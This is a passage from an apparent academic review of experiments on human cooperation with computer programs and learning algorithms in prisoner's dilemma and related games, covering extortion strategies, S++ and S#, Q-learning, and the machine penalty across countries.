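Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal as costly punishment. Among people who played against the strongly extortionate program, those who cooperated 10 percentage points less earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Each cent a person gave up therefore cost the program about 2.6 cents, which is close to typical values in experiments where people can pay to punish others. More than half of the participants also said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions.

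The costs are real, but it is less clear that people knew about them. Participants could discover the long-run benefit of cooperation only by trying it for a while against a partner that often defected in return. Someone who never discovers this benefit isn't deliberately accepting a loss to punish anyone. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex, yet people learned to cooperate with them. However, the generous programs may be easier to learn from, because they cooperate in the first round and sometimes after mutual defection. The extortionate programs never cooperate after mutual defection, so the person has to cooperate first.

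Plain reciprocity could also produce the pattern. A person who plays strict tit-for-tat would cooperate with either generous program in every round, and the program would cooperate back, but with the strongly extortionate program the pair would settle into permanent mutual defection after about three rounds on average. Responding in kind is therefore enough to produce a large gap, even in someone who ignores the total scores. People in the experiment did largely respond in kind, cooperating in 81% of rounds after the partner cooperated and 22% after the partner defected. These figures seem to pool people who met different programs, so they probably overstate how strongly each individual reciprocated.

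A fourth possibility is that people were bargaining. Press and Dyson compare playing against an extortioner to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might notice and ask for less, but it is useless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. The participants in Kiel and Hamburg had no way to know that their partner's strategy would never change.

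Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether more time and information would change the 2014 result. They used the two strong programs with 256 students at Zhejiang University, who played either at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. Half of the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, and the others were told only that they had a fixed opponent. Students who had 500 rounds and knew about the program cooperated 68% of the time with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one, which was not a significant difference. With these students, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, reversing the 2014 result.

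Neither a longer game nor knowing that the partner was a program was enough alone. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing cooperated less with the extortionate program as the game went on, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation. Students who knew but played only 60 rounds still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. It isn't clear why knowing mattered. People may care less about fairness towards a computer, or they may have realised that they could never get better terms from a fixed program. Students learned from the instructions both that the partner was a program and that its rule was fixed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Experiments that vary only the partner's label test the first explanation more directly.

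### A learning rule that weighs fairness

McAvoy and colleagues used the 2014 data to compare two accounts of how people learn. In both, a learner occasionally considers a small random change to their memory-one strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change only if it would raise their own average payoff. They call the alternative fairness-mediated team learning. With probability ω, this kind of learner adopts the change only if it would raise the two players' combined payoff, and with probability 1 − ω, only if it would narrow the gap between their payoffs.

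The probability depends on how unequal the payoffs currently are:

ω = exp(−(difference in payoffs)² / 2σ²).

Here σ measures the learner's tolerance of inequality. If σ is 0.1 and the payoffs differ by 0.1, the learner considers the combined payoff 61% of the time. If they differ by 0.3, this falls to about 1%, and the learner almost always tries to reduce the gap instead.

Learners following the two rules should respond differently to extortion. A selfish learner should come to cooperate with both strong programs, because that is the profitable reply to each. For a learner who cares about fairness, full cooperation with the generous program is ideal because it gives equal scores and the highest combined payoff. These two aims conflict with the extortionate program, where scores are equal only if both players earn P, so the fair outcome is mutual defection.

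McAvoy and colleagues simulated learners who began by cooperating 35% of the time and had 100 opportunities to revise their strategies. The selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, while the fairness-weighing learners cooperated fully only with the generous one. The human results look much more like those of the fairness-weighing learners. People cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds with either strong program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one.

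This is good evidence against selfish learning as McAvoy and colleagues define it. However, their simulated learners can reliably tell whether a change in strategy would raise their payoff, while real participants had to judge this from 60 rounds of partly random play. The evidence for fairness is weaker, because tit-for-tat also predicts cooperation with the generous program and not with the extortionate one. Fairness and reciprocity are also both consistent with the smaller gap in cooperation between the two mild programs. Cooperating with the mildly extortionate program produces less inequality, and a strict tit-for-tat player would take about eight rounds to reach permanent mutual defection with it, instead of three with the more extortionate program.

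McAvoy and colleagues also say that the gap disappears when people know they are playing a computer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this was true only in the 500-round games.

The fairness-weighing learning rule can also help learners cooperate. In simulations where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2, pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When one of the two used the fairness-weighing rule, most pairs did. Learners who cared only about the combined payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally and be exploited, and those who cared only about equality tended to end up with equal but low scores. These simulations show that the rule can work well between two learners, but they aren't evidence that people use it.

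### What a fixed partner leaves out

A fixed rule can't adapt, so these experiments measure how a person responds to a program, not how two players develop a joint strategy. Measures of the pair are particularly hard to interpret because they also depend on which program the experimenter chose. For example, someone who cooperates in every round achieves a mutual cooperation rate of 100% with the strongly generous program but only about 64% with the strongly extortionate one.

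The choice of program also limits how far the results generalise. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings tested. Similarly, a program's earnings against 16 biology students do not reliably predict how it would do against other people or programs.

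Punishment is harder still to study with a fixed partner, because the punished program can't improve its behaviour. Human partners can change, but in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners did not become more cooperative when people defected on them at a cost to themselves. Extortion was profitable in that experiment only because of a €10 bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, it was profitable without such a bonus when the rules allowed partners to be replaced. Extortionate players then earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for others in the same role. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of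 a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. A fixed program can reproduce the extortioner's stubbornness, but studying how two players reach or fail to reach an agreement requires a partner that adapts.

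## Experiments with algorithms that learn during play

When the program learns too, the pair can reach an arrangement that neither player started with. Experiments on this need an algorithm that learns fast, because people can't reasonably play more than about a hundred rounds with one partner, and many learning algorithms need thousands.

In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues paired each of eight algorithms with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. After 100 rounds, five were still earning about as much as they would have by choosing at random. Two had settled on mutual defection, and only one, S++, had reached mutual cooperation.

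### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 games

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared S++ with 24 other algorithms. Their benchmark was the full set of 144 two-player, two-choice games that differ in how the players rank the four outcomes. Only a few of these games are social dilemmas in the sense used here. The algorithms played one another for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and Crandall and colleagues ranked them at each length on six measures:

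- average payoff across all games and partners
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other algorithm did
- its worst result relative to the other algorithms
- how common it became over 10,000 generations in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures

The table shows seven of the 25.

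| Algorithm | Mean rank (best to worst) | Rank by average payoff at 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 (1 to 2) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bully, which holds out for the larger share | 4.8 (1 to 20) | 3, 2, 1 |
| Q-learning | 14.4 (4 to 20) | 17, 17, 7 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 15.3 (8 to 23) | 11, 14, 22 |
| Exp3, which minimises regret | 17.2 (6 to 25) | 19, 23, 11 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 (9 to 25) | 9, 17, 24 |
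| Random choice | 24.4 (23 to 25) | 24, 25, 25 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not across the whole set of games, and they fall further behind as games get longer. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the strategies not adapting to the partner. In Chicken, for example, if the partner always defects, a tit-for-tat player copies the defection and gets the worst payoff each time, when giving way would earn more.

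Methods that minimise regret also did poorly. Regret is how much better a player could have done by making one move throughout, if the partner's moves had stayed the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection always looks better by this measure, because the calculation leaves out the cooperation that the player would have lost by defecting. Minimising regret is also central to the best poker programs, but in two-player poker one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating.

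S++ ranked first or second on every measure at every game length. Jacob Crandall had designed S++ himself a few years earlier, so a repeat of the comparison by an independent group would be useful.

### How S++ and S# choose a strategy

S++ contains a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and learns which to follow. Crandall and colleagues extended it into S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which also exchanges cheap talk with its partner: non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. S# works in six steps.

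1. Before the first round, it computes its experts from the description of the game.
2. It calculates the highest payoff that each expert could be expected to earn, and keeps the experts for which this is at least as high as its aspiration level. The aspiration level is the average payoff per round that the program currently treats as achievable.
3. From these, it keeps the experts whose plans match the partner's latest proposal. If there are none, it goes back to the list from step 2.
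4. It picks one of the remaining experts with a "satisficing" rule, which accepts an option that is good enough and doesn't search for the best one.
5. It follows that expert for a set number of rounds, m, and sends messages that describe what the expert is doing.
6. It updates its aspiration level and its experts, then returns to step 2.

S++ skips step 3 and sends no messages, so the two programs are identical when players can't communicate.

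The version that people played had 13 experts. Ten come from five possible compromises between the players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, one compromise is steady mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points per round. Another alternates between mutual cooperation and letting the program exploit its partner, which gives the program an average of 4 and the partner 1.5. For each compromise, one expert plays its part. A second expert also punishes a partner who deviates, until the partner has earned less in total than they would have by sticking to the plan. Someone who defects once on steady cooperation gets 5 instead of 3. If they keep defecting, two rounds of punishment at 1 point each bring their total to 7, compared with the 9 they would have earned by cooperating. The other three experts are a strategy that guarantees the highest possible minimum payoff,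 a "preventative" strategy and a simple learning algorithm.

The aspiration level determines how long the program holds out for a favourable deal. After each set of m rounds, it changes as follows:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those m rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that λᵐ is 0.8, the aspiration level is 4, and the program demands the deal that pays it 4. If the partner refuses and defects, the program earns about 1 a round and its aspiration level falls to 3.4, then to 2.92. Steady mutual cooperation pays 3, so it is now good enough.

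In simulated games of Chicken, two copies of S++ each began by demanding the larger share, then moved to fair cooperation when that failed. Against Bully, S++ learned to give way, which is the best reply. It also learned to exploit a weaker learning algorithm. S++ cooperates when that raises its own payoff, and a partner who never resists may do badly against it.

Each expert in S# has its own script of messages. An expert that punishes deviations starts by proposing a plan and threatening to punish the partner for breaking it. It then sends praise if the partner follows the plan and a complaint if not. During the punishment it sends messages expressing pleasure at the partner's losses, and afterwards it sends a message of forgiveness. The messages describe the strategy that S# is following, so it usually does what it has proposed.

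Because S# acts on its partner's proposals, a partner could exploit it by repeatedly promising to cooperate and then defecting. S# therefore gives less weight to proposals from a partner who breaks them. It also stops sending messages when the partner repeatedly ignores S#'s proposals.

### What happened when people played S++ and S#

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 220 people. The first study paired people with S++, an older learning algorithm and one another in four games without messages. Pairs of S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

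Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues earlier reported what appears to be the same experiment. Their 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played at least 50 rounds of each game without knowing whether a partner was a person. S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other, while the older algorithm earned less. In all four games, S++ paired with a copy of itself earned more than people paired with S++.

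Only two of these games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, are matrix game social dilemmas. In the others, each player had three choices. To cover those games too, Crandall and colleagues defined mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. With the payoffs used here, this means both players cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and taking turns to win in one of the three-choice games. The 30% figure therefore reflects both failures to cooperate and failures to find a less obvious pattern.

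The final study tested cheap talk. Sixty-six volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game (in which players do well by taking turns), again without knowing who or what their partner was. Some conditions let both players send messages before each round. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair.

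People could send only the phrases that S# used. There were 19 of these, according to a 2017 preprint of the paper, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues' *Cooperating with Machines*. The restriction made the comparison fair, since both players had the same vocabulary. But it also meant that S# did not have to interpret ordinary language, whereas a language model in free-form chat does.

S# sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated it about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages, and they were about as likely to think it was human as they were to think a human partner was. With 66 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The results also apply only to people who don't know they are playing a machine, whereas participants in a later experiment were told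 whether S++ was a human or a bot.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from sending messages and how much from responding to them. One of the other studies suggests that sending them is enough to help. In that study, an early version of S# that could send messages but ignored its partner's messages earned substantially more with people when it was allowed to send them. They played the "Block Game", in which two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each has three. The players can split the blocks evenly for 18 points each, or let one player have the best set for 40 points while the other gets 10. Alternating who gets the best set averages 25 points each.

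### Why S# cooperated better with its own copy

Pairs of S# with messages cooperated far more consistently than pairs of people or mixed pairs. Even without messages, two copies of S# did as well as people with messages. Crandall and colleagues point to two habits that people lacked. Once a pair had cooperated for a couple of rounds, S# rarely deviated, while many people did. Nearly all of the people who deviated earned less. Many people also broke their promises.

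Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# if everyone had stuck with cooperation once it was established and kept their word. This assumes that nothing else about people's play would have changed, but partners might take advantage of people who always kept their word. Still, the estimate shows that an algorithm's results with its own copy are a poor guide to its results with people, because people may lack the two habits that the copy shares.

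Unlike a fixed program, S# can make an offer, give up on it, or respond to the person's offer. Crandall and colleagues could therefore measure how long a pair took to settle on cooperation and whether it lasted.

The drawback of a learning algorithm is that it doesn't behave the same way with every participant. The strategy S# follows at any moment depends on earlier play in that pair and partly on chance. If one pair cooperates and another doesn't, the person in the first pair may be more cooperative, or S# may have happened to start with a more generous expert. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of average results with S# and with people. But we can't tell which player was responsible for the outcome in any particular pair, and a person's cooperation rate partly reflects what S# did.

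### Training the algorithm first

Researchers can regain some control by letting the algorithm learn before the experiment and then keeping its strategy fixed. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) did this in an online experiment with 1,847 people, reported in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*. Everyone played ten supergames of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. Each participant faced one of three types of opponent and knew which type.

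- Human: another participant.
- Imitator: a program that copies human play. For each supergame, it picks someone from the human condition at random and chooses moves in proportion to what that person did in similar situations.
- Optimizer: a program that had already learned to maximise its own payoff by playing against the Imitator. Its moves can depend on the first round and the previous round.

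Blonski and colleagues wanted to know whether people's cooperation follows the risk-dominance threshold, which is δ = 0.583 for these payoffs. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, leaving out the first three supergames. The second column gives the result of the theory section's calculation for these payoffs.

| δ | Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile | With a human | With the Imitator | With the Optimizer | Optimizer's own first move |
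|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 41% | 26% | 10% | Always defects |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | 30% | 8% | Always defects |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | 65% | 57% | Always cooperates |

People cooperated significantly less with the Imitator than with other people at every δ. The Imitator plays much as people do, so this is good evidence that knowing the partner is a machine reduces cooperation. Participants weren't told what happened to the machine's earnings. People in such experiments usually assume that nobody receives them, so participants may have seen no reason to care about the machine's score.

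The Optimizer results are harder to interpret because both the partner's description and its behaviour changed. Blonski and colleagues emphasise that people's choices fit the theory best in this condition. Cooperation was 48 percentage points higher above the threshold than below it, compared with 29 points when people played each other. However, the Optimizer always defected first at the two lower values of δ, and people who repeatedly face defection have good reason to defect too. In the first supergame, more than half of participants opened with cooperation, whichever type of opponent they faced. The close fit may therefore reflect what people learned about this program more than a general tendency to follow the threshold.

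The Optimizer's own first moves matched the threshold perfectly, but at only three values of δ, only one of which was above it. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit just as well.

At δ = 0.85, people opened with cooperation less often against the Optimizer than against other people, even though the Optimizer always opened with cooperation. Blonski and colleagues conclude that people's reluctance to cooperate with an algorithm outweighed the encouragement from its cooperation. But people earned 87 points a round against the Optimizer, which earned 56, compared with 70 against each other. When one player exploits the other, their scores for that round differ by 120 points, so the average gap of 31 points means that people exploited the program in at least a quarter of rounds. Some of the defection was probably profit-seeking against a program that was slow to punish it.

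### Q-learning and the strategies people use

Many economists study Q-learning, the reward-estimating method described earlier. In the version that Kasberger and colleagues compared with human pairs, the program keeps a separate estimate of each move's long-run payoff for each situation, meaning each possible outcome of the previous round. After a move, it updates its estimate as follows:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation),

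where α is the learning rate, set to 0.15. The program's δ plays the same role as the continuation probability does for people. Kasberger and colleagues used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and δ. These are the cooperation rates for the two higher values of R, with the algorithms measured after training.

| δ | People, R = 40 | Algorithms, R = 40 | People, R = 48 | Algorithms, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
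| 0.50 | 21% | 0% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 39% | 89% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 88% | 60% |

Raising R or δ generally increases cooperation for both people and algorithms, but the algorithms need stronger incentives. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, most human choices were cooperative, while the algorithms almost never cooperated.

People and algorithms responded similarly to incentives but used quite different strategies. Kasberger and colleagues estimated that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of human strategies when R was at least 40 and δ at least 0.9. The algorithms often learned a strategy that none of the people seemed to use, which the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift. It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. At R = 48 and δ of 0.9 or more, it was the most common strategy among algorithms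 that trained with a single partner, but it disappeared when ten algorithms took turns playing one another.

Two copies of this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Kasberger and colleagues didn't pair the algorithms with people, but it is easy to work out how the strategy would do against common human strategies after the first few rounds.

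| The program's partner | Repeating pattern (program's move first) | Mutual cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | CC, DD | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | CD, DC, DD | 0% |
| Grim trigger or constant defection | CD, DD | 0% |
| Unconditional cooperation | DC | 0% |

A program from a pair that cooperates half the time in training would almost never cooperate with a person using any of these strategies. With R = 48, someone who always cooperated would get 12 points a round while the program got 50. The program could learn to do better if it kept updating its estimates, but Q-learning typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, far more than any person will play.

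## Experiments that change only what people believe about their partner

People may cooperate less with a machine because it plays differently from a person, or because they know it is a machine. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. To measure it, experimenters have to change the belief while keeping the partner's play the same. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that language models can overcome the penalty in games with communication, but most of the experiments below used simpler machines and no messages.

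Comparing openly human partners with openly artificial ones doesn't isolate the penalty. Write C(belief, player) for people's cooperation rate, where "belief" is what they think the partner is and "player" is what it really is. Then

C(human, human) − C(machine, machine) = [C(human, human) − C(machine, human)] + [C(machine, human) − C(machine, machine)].

The first bracket is the penalty, because only the belief changes. The second bracket is the effect of the machine's different play. If the machine is better than a person at getting its partner to cooperate, this effect is negative and can offset the penalty, making it hard to detect.

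To change only what people believe about their partner, experimenters can misinform them about whether the partner is a person or a machine, or program the machine to play as people do. They can also use a one-shot game in which both players choose at the same time, so neither sees how the other plays before choosing.

### Varying true and stated identity independently

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, recruited 698 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Half played S++, the learning algorithm that chooses among ready-made strategies, and half played another person. Within each group, the experimenters told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or an algorithm and told the others the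 opposite, so about half of all participants were misinformed.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot S++ and 41% with humans. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed they were playing a bot. If the partner's stated identity had the same effect with S++ as with humans, these figures imply roughly the following cooperation rates.

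| | Person believes partner is human | Person believes partner is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is S++** | 51% | 41% |
| **Partner is human** | 46% | 36% |

S++ did better than a human partner when people thought it was human, and worse when they knew it was an AI. By the end of the game, S++ identified as an AI did about as well as a human partner identified as human, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

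The stated identity made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after allowing for how often the partner had cooperated so far. Believing that the partner was human raised second-round cooperation about half as much as seeing the partner cooperate in the first round did. The penalty may appear only once people have seen some play, but the first-round estimate is too imprecise to rule out a penalty from the start.

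The 10-point figure also reflects more than people's attitudes, because both players adapt over 50 rounds. S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as its aspiration level falls, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that this level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A little reluctance at the start can grow, so some of the later gap may come from how S++ responded to people.

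They also tried to remove the penalty with advice. Before the game, they told 190 people who knew they were facing a bot that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These people played much like those who had received no advice. One sentence of advice is a weak intervention, and participants had no particular reason to believe it. The data behind the advice are also ambiguous. People who cooperated more with bots earned more (the correlation was 0.58), but anyone whose partner happened to be cooperative would tend both to cooperate and to earn more.

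### Do people distrust machines or exploit them?

People may defect on a machine to protect themselves or to exploit it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments designed to distinguish these explanations, with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once and, in most of the experiments, also predicted what the partner would do. The experimenters told everyone truthfully whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated at random, at the same rate as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

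Three of the games were simultaneous, with these payoffs in points worth $0.02 each:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: T = 100, R = 70, P = 30, S = 0
- Chicken: T = 100, R = 70, S = 20, P = 0
- Stag Hunt: R = 100, T = 50, P = 50, S = 0

In a fourth game, the Trust game, the players move in turn. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The first player has reason to fear exploitation but cannot exploit anyone. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so the only payoff-based reason to defect is greed.

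The table puts the two cases without greed first.

| Game and role | Greed | Fear | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | None | 30 | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Stag Hunt | None | 50 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 30 | None | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Chicken | 30 | None | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
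| Prisoner's Dilemma | 30 | 30 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game. They cooperated significantly less with the AI only in games where they could gain by exploiting it, as one would expect if the cause were exploitation rather than distrust.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Among those who expected defection, the rates were 17% and 16%. So the gap came almost entirely from people who expected the AI to cooperate. If people had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from a human, but had otherwise behaved the same, 38% would have cooperated with it instead of 36%. Lower expectations therefore account for only about 3 points of the 13-point gap.

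The 41-point gap for second players in the Trust game is far too large to be chance, but the gaps in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are significant only because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction. The usual two-sided tests would give p-values of 0.051 and 0.055, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The Stag Hunt result also doesn't rule out a penalty. With about 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −5 to 16 points, which includes a gap as large as the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among people who expected cooperation in the Stag Hunt, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI, which would be a mild form of distrust.

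The Stag Hunt also tests whether people want to beat the machine, since a player has to give up 50 points to finish ahead of a cooperator. Most people didn't give up the points, so a wish to win even with a lower score can't explain much of the penalty.

People might have expected the AI to cooperate because the instructions described it as software being developed to be sensitive to outcomes in a similar way to humans. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and Chicken with 636 more people and left this description out for half of them. The others learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited it in the Trust game. The results for Chicken were weaker. People cooperated more than before, which Karpus and colleagues attributed partly to less exploitation and partly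 to greater caution and willingness to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Another limitation of the Trust game is that a first player who hands over the decision may just be hoping for 70 points instead of 30, so a second player who takes everything isn't necessarily betraying a kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed a "Reciprocity" game to deal with this. The first player can pass the decision to the second, who can pass it back. The first player then either splits four stars equally or takes them all, with each star worth $0.50. The second player cannot gain by passing the decision back, so that choice is purely generous. After the second player had passed it back, 43% of first players shared the stars with a human and 22% shared them with an AI. People who took everything also reported less guilt if their victim was an AI.

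### Guilt in Japan and the United States

If people exploit machines because they don't feel guilty about it, the penalty should be smaller where people do feel guilty. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from the 2021 experiments. The Japanese participants played the same Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma, with translated instructions and similar stakes.

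| Game and role | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant. After the game, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and they felt about as guilty when they had exploited a human.

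The paper's abstract describes exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Among Japanese participants who either played second in the Trust game or expected their partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The researchers calculate that the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. There is better evidence that the drop in cooperation with AI is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not significant.

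The Japanese experiments also took place during the pandemic, between June and August 2021, while the American ones apparently took place before it. Americans seem to have exploited the AI somewhat less when they played Chicken during the pandemic, so timing may explain part of the difference between the countries.

The guilt scores fit the explanation but can't confirm it. They cover only people who chose to exploit their partner, not those who cooperated because they would have felt too guilty, so they may understate how guilty people in either country expected to feel. People might also feel less guilt because they have already decided that exploiting a machine is acceptable. Karpus and colleagues call the link correlational and suggest other reasons for the difference between countries, including concern for reputation and a greater tendency in Japan to imagine a human who benefits from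 the AI's success.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

Exploiting a human partner leaves that person with less money. In many experiments with machines, nobody receives the machine's points, so exploiting it harms no one. Choosing 100 points over 70 is then close to accepting free money from the experimenter, and calling this "exploitation" may be misleading.

The 2021 replication addressed part of this concern by sending the AI's earnings to an institution. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that an institution is not the same as a particular person who loses money.

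In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) used an artificial agent that acted as a human would and earned money for a human. Their laboratory experiment included one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and repeated ones with a fixed number of rounds. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in the one-shot games, but less likely to in the repeated games. The experimenters also recorded what people expected their partner to do, and defined exploitation as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. People exploited the agent more often than they exploited humans, even though a human would lose money as a result.

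Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, also studied machines that act for people. In a preregistered online experiment with 3,552 participants, a language model could decide for one of the players in several two-player games. When people knew that the model was deciding for the other player, they became less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well, even though the outcome still affected a real person.

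People responded differently when they could only suspect that a language model was involved. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the same study, reports that harmful decisions did not become more common when players could use the model secretly. Participants believed that others might be using it, and they handed more of their own decisions to it when nobody would know.

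These results make it unlikely that the lack of a victim fully explains the penalty. They don't show that the recipient is irrelevant, which would require an experiment that varies only who gets the machine's earnings. A human beneficiary may well reduce the penalty without removing it. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined what another person earned.

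### Faces, emotions and gender labels

If the penalty depends on how people see the machine, changing the machine's appearance might change the penalty. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) tested this with 945 people in the United States and Japan, who played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 4 and S = 2. The experimenters told some people that their partner was human and others that it was a machine. Everyone actually played against a computer script that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat.

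The partner had a virtual face typical of either the participant's own country or the other country. It showed one of three patterns of emotion. A "cooperative" face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the person. A "competitive" face swapped the two emotions, and a neutral face didn't change.

When their partner had a foreign-looking face, people cooperated 41% of the time if they believed the partner was human and 34% if they believed it was a machine. The gap was not significant when the foreign-looking face showed cooperative emotions, or when the face looked as if it came from the participant's own country. de Melo and Terada conclude that people treat machines as outsiders by default and that a familiar face or friendly emotions can overcome this.

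The effect of emotion is fairly convincing. With foreign-looking partners, cooperation averaged 45% for cooperative faces and 29% for competitive ones. This 16-point difference is more than twice the difference between supposed humans and supposed machines. The effect of a familiar face is less certain. De Melo and Terada analysed familiar and foreign faces separately, and a significant gap between humans and machines for one but not the other doesn't show that the gaps differ. They also note that when the face was neutral, people tended to cooperate more with foreign-looking humans than with familiar-looking ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from extra generosity towards foreign-looking humans rather than reduced cooperation with machines.

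They found no significant difference between Japanese and American participants, unlike the 2025 comparison. Several differences in design might explain this. One is that the script always opened with a defection, so participants had no cooperative first move to exploit. In the 2025 comparison, the national difference was clearest when people knew that their partner had just cooperated.

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, varied the partner's gender as well as whether it was supposedly human. They had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with ten different partners, eight of which had a gender label. People cooperated with 50.7% of the partners described as human and 47.8% of those described as AI, a difference that was not significant. Their reasons for defecting did seem to differ. When people defected,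 they expected their partner to cooperate 30% of the time if it was described as human and 41% of the time if it was described as AI. Exploitation, meaning defecting while expecting cooperation, therefore made up about 15% of all choices with supposed humans and 21% with AI.

Gender made a larger difference than being a machine.

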